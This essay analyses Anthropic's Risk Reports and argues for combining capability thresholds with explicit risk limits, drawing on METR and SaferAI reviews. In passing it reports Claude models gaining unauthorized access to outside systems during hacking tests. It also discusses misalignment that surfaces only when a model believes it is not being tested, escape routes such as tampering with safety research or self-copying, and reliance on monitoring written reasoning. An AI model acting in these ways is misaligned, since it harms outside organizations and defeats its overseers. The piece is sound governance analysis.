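In continuous risk assessment, a developer assesses its models every few months, whether or not any of them has reached a named capability level. It gathers evidence about what the models can do, how they behave and how well its safeguards work. It then estimates the residual risk for each threat model and explains why it thinks going ahead is justified. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a detailed example. Anthropic still has capability thresholds, so the reports don't show how a company would behave without any, but most of their content doesn't depend on whether a model has crossed one.

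Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), including Karnofsky, concluded that there was a very low but not quite negligible risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the pilot with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

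### How a Risk Report works

The February 2026 report covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. For each danger, Anthropic describes the threat, the relevant models and its safeguards, and then rates the risk. It considers all its models, including those only its staff can use. It discusses both its marginal risk and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Including the wider risk makes it harder for a company to excuse its practices by arguing that it adds little risk itself.

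Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage and from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research "very low". It rated novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It then argued that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because being a leading AI company lets it, for example, inform the world about AI and show that safety practices are workable.

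The August report has a more formal argument about misalignment. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behavior in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each kind, it breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

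The total risk is the sum of the three kinds of risk, and Anthropic argues that each is small. For example, it thinks its models are bad at hiding what they are doing, so a model that planned something harmful would probably reveal it in its written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that if it is wrong about this, many of its other claims fail too.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out that the equation is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure the quantities in it. Mowshowitz also doubts that misalignment limited to particular circumstances is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since it could appear only when the model assigns a very low probability to being tested. Another objection is that Anthropic considers eight routes to disaster, such as a model tampering with safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and preparing for these may not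 prepare the company for one it hasn't thought of.

These are serious objections, but critics could make them only because Anthropic had published its reasoning. If Anthropic had said only that a model was below a threshold, they would have had much less to dispute.

### A higher rating without a new level

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

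These incidents revealed information about the models' behavior and Anthropic's controls that a capability threshold would have missed, because the models could have been equally good at hacking whether or not they attacked the wrong target. Anthropic decided it should be less confident without any model having to reach a new capability level.

The change was mostly a precaution. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but raised the rating because it had become less certain. The rating rose even though the definition of the threat had become slightly narrower. Anthropic's February account of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the August section on misalignment leaves out honest mistakes. The definition of a threat can therefore change between reports, just as the wording of a threshold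 can, and a reader who follows only the ratings might not notice.

Later evidence suggests the February rating rested on an incomplete record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The February report focused on this model, but Anthropic didn't discover the incident until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff found them while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

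Frequent assessments are only as reliable as the records they draw on. If an incident goes unnoticed, a company can repeat its assessment every month and get the same reassuring answer. Preparing evidence for METR led Anthropic to find what it had missed, so outside scrutiny helped before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Eleven months without filters

The August report also disclosed a lapse in Anthropic's biological safeguards. The company pays contractors, through outside vendors, to chat with its models and rate the answers. In May 2025, Anthropic first released a model with the classifiers it had built for its biology threshold. On the platforms the contractors used, those classifiers blocked nothing until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

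The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so conversations that should have been flagged never reached a reviewer. Anthropic relied on vendors to vet contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers covered by its threshold for known weapons. Anthropic believes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors as a red-teamer, someone who tries to get a model to do harmful things.

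To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 from the red-teaming exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

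The result is more reassuring about ordinary contractors than about the attacker Anthropic described. Someone who had taken a red-teaming job to get dangerous information would appear among the 378, and staff read only 30 of those. If a random sample of 30 contains no misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could still contain some, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even reading all 378 would not settle whether there was misuse, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information. The reliability of the whole search also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

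Anthropic disclosed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them direct access to Anthropic's models. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. The company ended the access within 90 minutes of confirming an outside tip.

The threshold had already served its purpose by leading Anthropic to build the classifiers, and further tests of a model's biological knowledge would not have shown that the classifiers were off for 50,000 people. An if-then commitment could include regular audits of safeguards, which might have caught the problem, but a threshold doesn't give a company a reason to check again once the safeguards are supposedly in place.

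The February Risk Report missed the lapse as well, so continuous assessment failed on its first attempt to find a problem that was already nine months old. Anthropic later wrote that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". But the report included a risk estimate that the company could later correct. If Anthropic had announced only that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard, it would have had no estimate to revise. In August, it changed its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" and warned that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about.

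### What "low" means

Anthropic is more precise about the size of the harm than about its probability. In February it gave priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, such as from 2 percent to 3 percent. But the report's summary gives no probability for "very low" or "low", so a reader cannot tell whether the change in August meant the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

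Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK, a nuclear plant may not expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year, and regulators regard a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk threshold could also be verbal, such as a rule to go ahead only if the risk is "low", but Koessler and colleagues found that such limits appear to be very uncommon in regulation.

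Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons, described earlier, shows how wide a range of risk the word "low" can cover. Multiplying its figures gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 that a given group builds such a weapon and that someone then uses it or it escapes within a decade. The total risk also depends on how many such groups there are. If there were 100 (an invented number), the chance of at least one such event in a decade would be between about 1 in 2,000 and almost 1 in 5, and few people would call both ends of that range low.

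Most of the uncertainty comes from the lack of data on each step of an attack, though some of the data may improve. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an October reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. A count of such attempts over several years would help narrow the first figure in the chain, although it would miss anyone the company failed to notice.

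For sabotage, the February report describes two cases that might serve as the ends of a rough scale. If models could not reliably do complex technical work, and people closely reviewed everything they did, Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider serious harm "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products and internal systems. The company was evidently moving toward the second case, but no figure shows how far it had gone.

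### No rating stops a release

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that a Risk Report isn't timed to a model release and isn't a way to stop one. After Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it did not broadly slow its development, but it said it had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The rating may have had nothing to do with that decision, since the model could be specialized for internal work, or Anthropic could have been worried about misuse or about helping its rivals.

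Anthropic's cost-benefit test does not set a limit either. The benefits the company cites come from being among the leading developers, and they remain whatever the risk rating. If the company thinks they are very large, it can justify a "moderate" risk in the same way as a "low" one. A less careful competitor could make the same argument about its own benefits to the world. Amodei has defended the 2026 policy, with its weaker commitments to stop, as necessary for flexibility. This has some merit, because a fixed limit can be wrong, but others then have to trust the company to notice when the risk has become too high and to act against its own commercial interest.

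A company may rate risk more honestly when a rating has no burdensome consequences, because it has less reason to avoid an unwelcome one. The same is true of declaring a threshold crossed. Even so, people inside Anthropic disagreed strongly about whether to raise the misalignment rating to "low", with senior staff on both sides. The company raised it as a precaution, while believing that its evidence still supported the lower rating. It seems unlikely that it would have done so if the higher rating had required it to withdraw a model.

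### Who checks the estimate

In October 2026, METR published an outside review of the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

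The reason the risk is low matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each have a model with a 5 percent chance of being seriously misaligned. At the first company, a misaligned model would have a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards would stop half of its attempts. At the second, the chance would be 50 percent, but safeguards would stop 99 percent of attempts. The risk is 1 in 4,000 at both, and both could call it "low".

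Now suppose both companies build models that would certainly be able to cause a catastrophe if they were misaligned, and nothing else changes. The risk at the company with weak safeguards rises to 1 in 40. At the company with strong ones it rises to 1 in 2,000, assuming the safeguards work as well against a more capable model, which is optimistic. If METR is right, Anthropic was closer to the company with weak safeguards. Such a company particularly needs to know when its models become more capable, and a capability threshold is one way to make sure it finds out.

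The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change during its checks. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, outsiders might not have learned that it existed. In the same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

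Redactions can still leave the public dependent on the reviewer's judgment, as they did in METR's study of automated research. A threshold doesn't remove this problem, but it gives the reviewer a narrower question to answer. METR could agree that the risk from the July models was low and still say that the models had plausibly crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic had published only a risk rating, METR would have had nothing to disagree with, and readers would not have received its warning about the threshold.

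The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ordered an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the report with internal messages, documents and code. The review, which took 24 minutes to produce, called the misalignment argument candid and largely faithful but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and accepted them as fair. The review probably made the report more candid, but it was hardly an independent safety assessment because Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model.

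An outside body can also carry out the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. In a later progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it or, as with Model 2, never release it. Assessing several companies in the same period also makes them easier to compare, but each has to agree to take part.

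### The case for a limit on risk

A risk threshold would give the Risk Reports the stopping point they lack. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on how much a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They argue that such limits are more principled than capability thresholds because they are defined by the harm itself.

The main objection is that risk estimates are highly unreliable, so a company can easily argue them down. AI models also have so many uses that it is hard to say how much risk their benefits justify. Somebody has to decide how to weigh those benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when the estimate is uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these choices, since the public bears the risk.

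For these reasons, they recommend that a risk threshold should inform a company's decisions but not determine them. Its main use would be to help set the company's capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators similarly use limits on risk to work out which safety measures a plant needs. The operator then has to show that it has those measures, which is easier than showing that an accident is unlikely enough.

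AI companies have done little to define how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Most used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

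The scores predate Anthropic's February rewrite and cover what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry. But a company could raise its score to 54 percent by adopting the best existing practice on each criterion. It would still be weak on analyzing and evaluating risk, where it would score only 39 percent.

The SaferAI researchers point out that a company without an explicit limit still has an implicit one. It decides how much risk to accept when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't see that limit or tell whether the company later loosens it. The same is true of a company that publishes ratings without saying which one would be too high.

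### Combining levels and limits

A company can use a capability level to decide when to assess a model more closely and a risk limit to decide what to do. Anthropic used a capability level this way in February 2026, when it prepared a report on Claude Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage in order to comply with its policy. METR (2026) then reviewed an unredacted version. The threshold for AI research thus led to a deeper assessment and an outside check, but there was no limit that would have stopped the release if the assessment had gone badly.

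The SaferAI study describes a process in which a company would first decide how much risk it can accept. It would then pair each measure of danger with a measure of how well the safeguards work, so that a given level of danger requires a given level of protection. If the company could not meet that requirement, it would pause development or deployment until it could.

The earlier example shows how the pairs would work. If the chance of serious misalignment is 5 percent and the company will accept a risk of at most 1 in 2,000, the weakest safeguards it can use depend on what the model can do.

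| Chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe | Risk without safeguards | Share of the harm that safeguards may let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 in 2,000 | All of it |
| 20 percent | 1 in 100 | 5 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 in 20 | 1 percent |

The 1 percent row is a capability threshold, because it marks the point above which the company needs safeguards. Unlike most published thresholds, it comes with a reason for its placement, and the table shows how much stronger the safeguards must become as the model improves. A company that can stop only 90 percent of the harm could not go ahead with a model in the 20 percent row.

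The numbers remain easy to dispute. If the company argued the chance of misalignment down to 1 percent, it could let through 5 percent of the harm in the last row instead of 1 percent. To prevent this, a policy could set cautious values for the figures that are hardest to estimate and let the company lower them only if an outside reviewer agreed. Evaluators would also need tests that indicate which row a model belongs in, and the experience with biological weapons suggests that this will be difficult. They might at least agree that a model falls between two rows, and the company could then use the stricter requirement.

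A combined policy would need to reassess risk regularly, not only when a model's capabilities increased. It would also need an extra assessment whenever a safeguard failed or a model behaved in an unexpected and dangerous way. The filters on the contractors' conversations, for example, failed for eleven months for reasons unrelated to the models' capabilities. If a new estimate exceeded the limit, the company would have to improve its safeguards or restrict the model, even if the model had been on sale for months.
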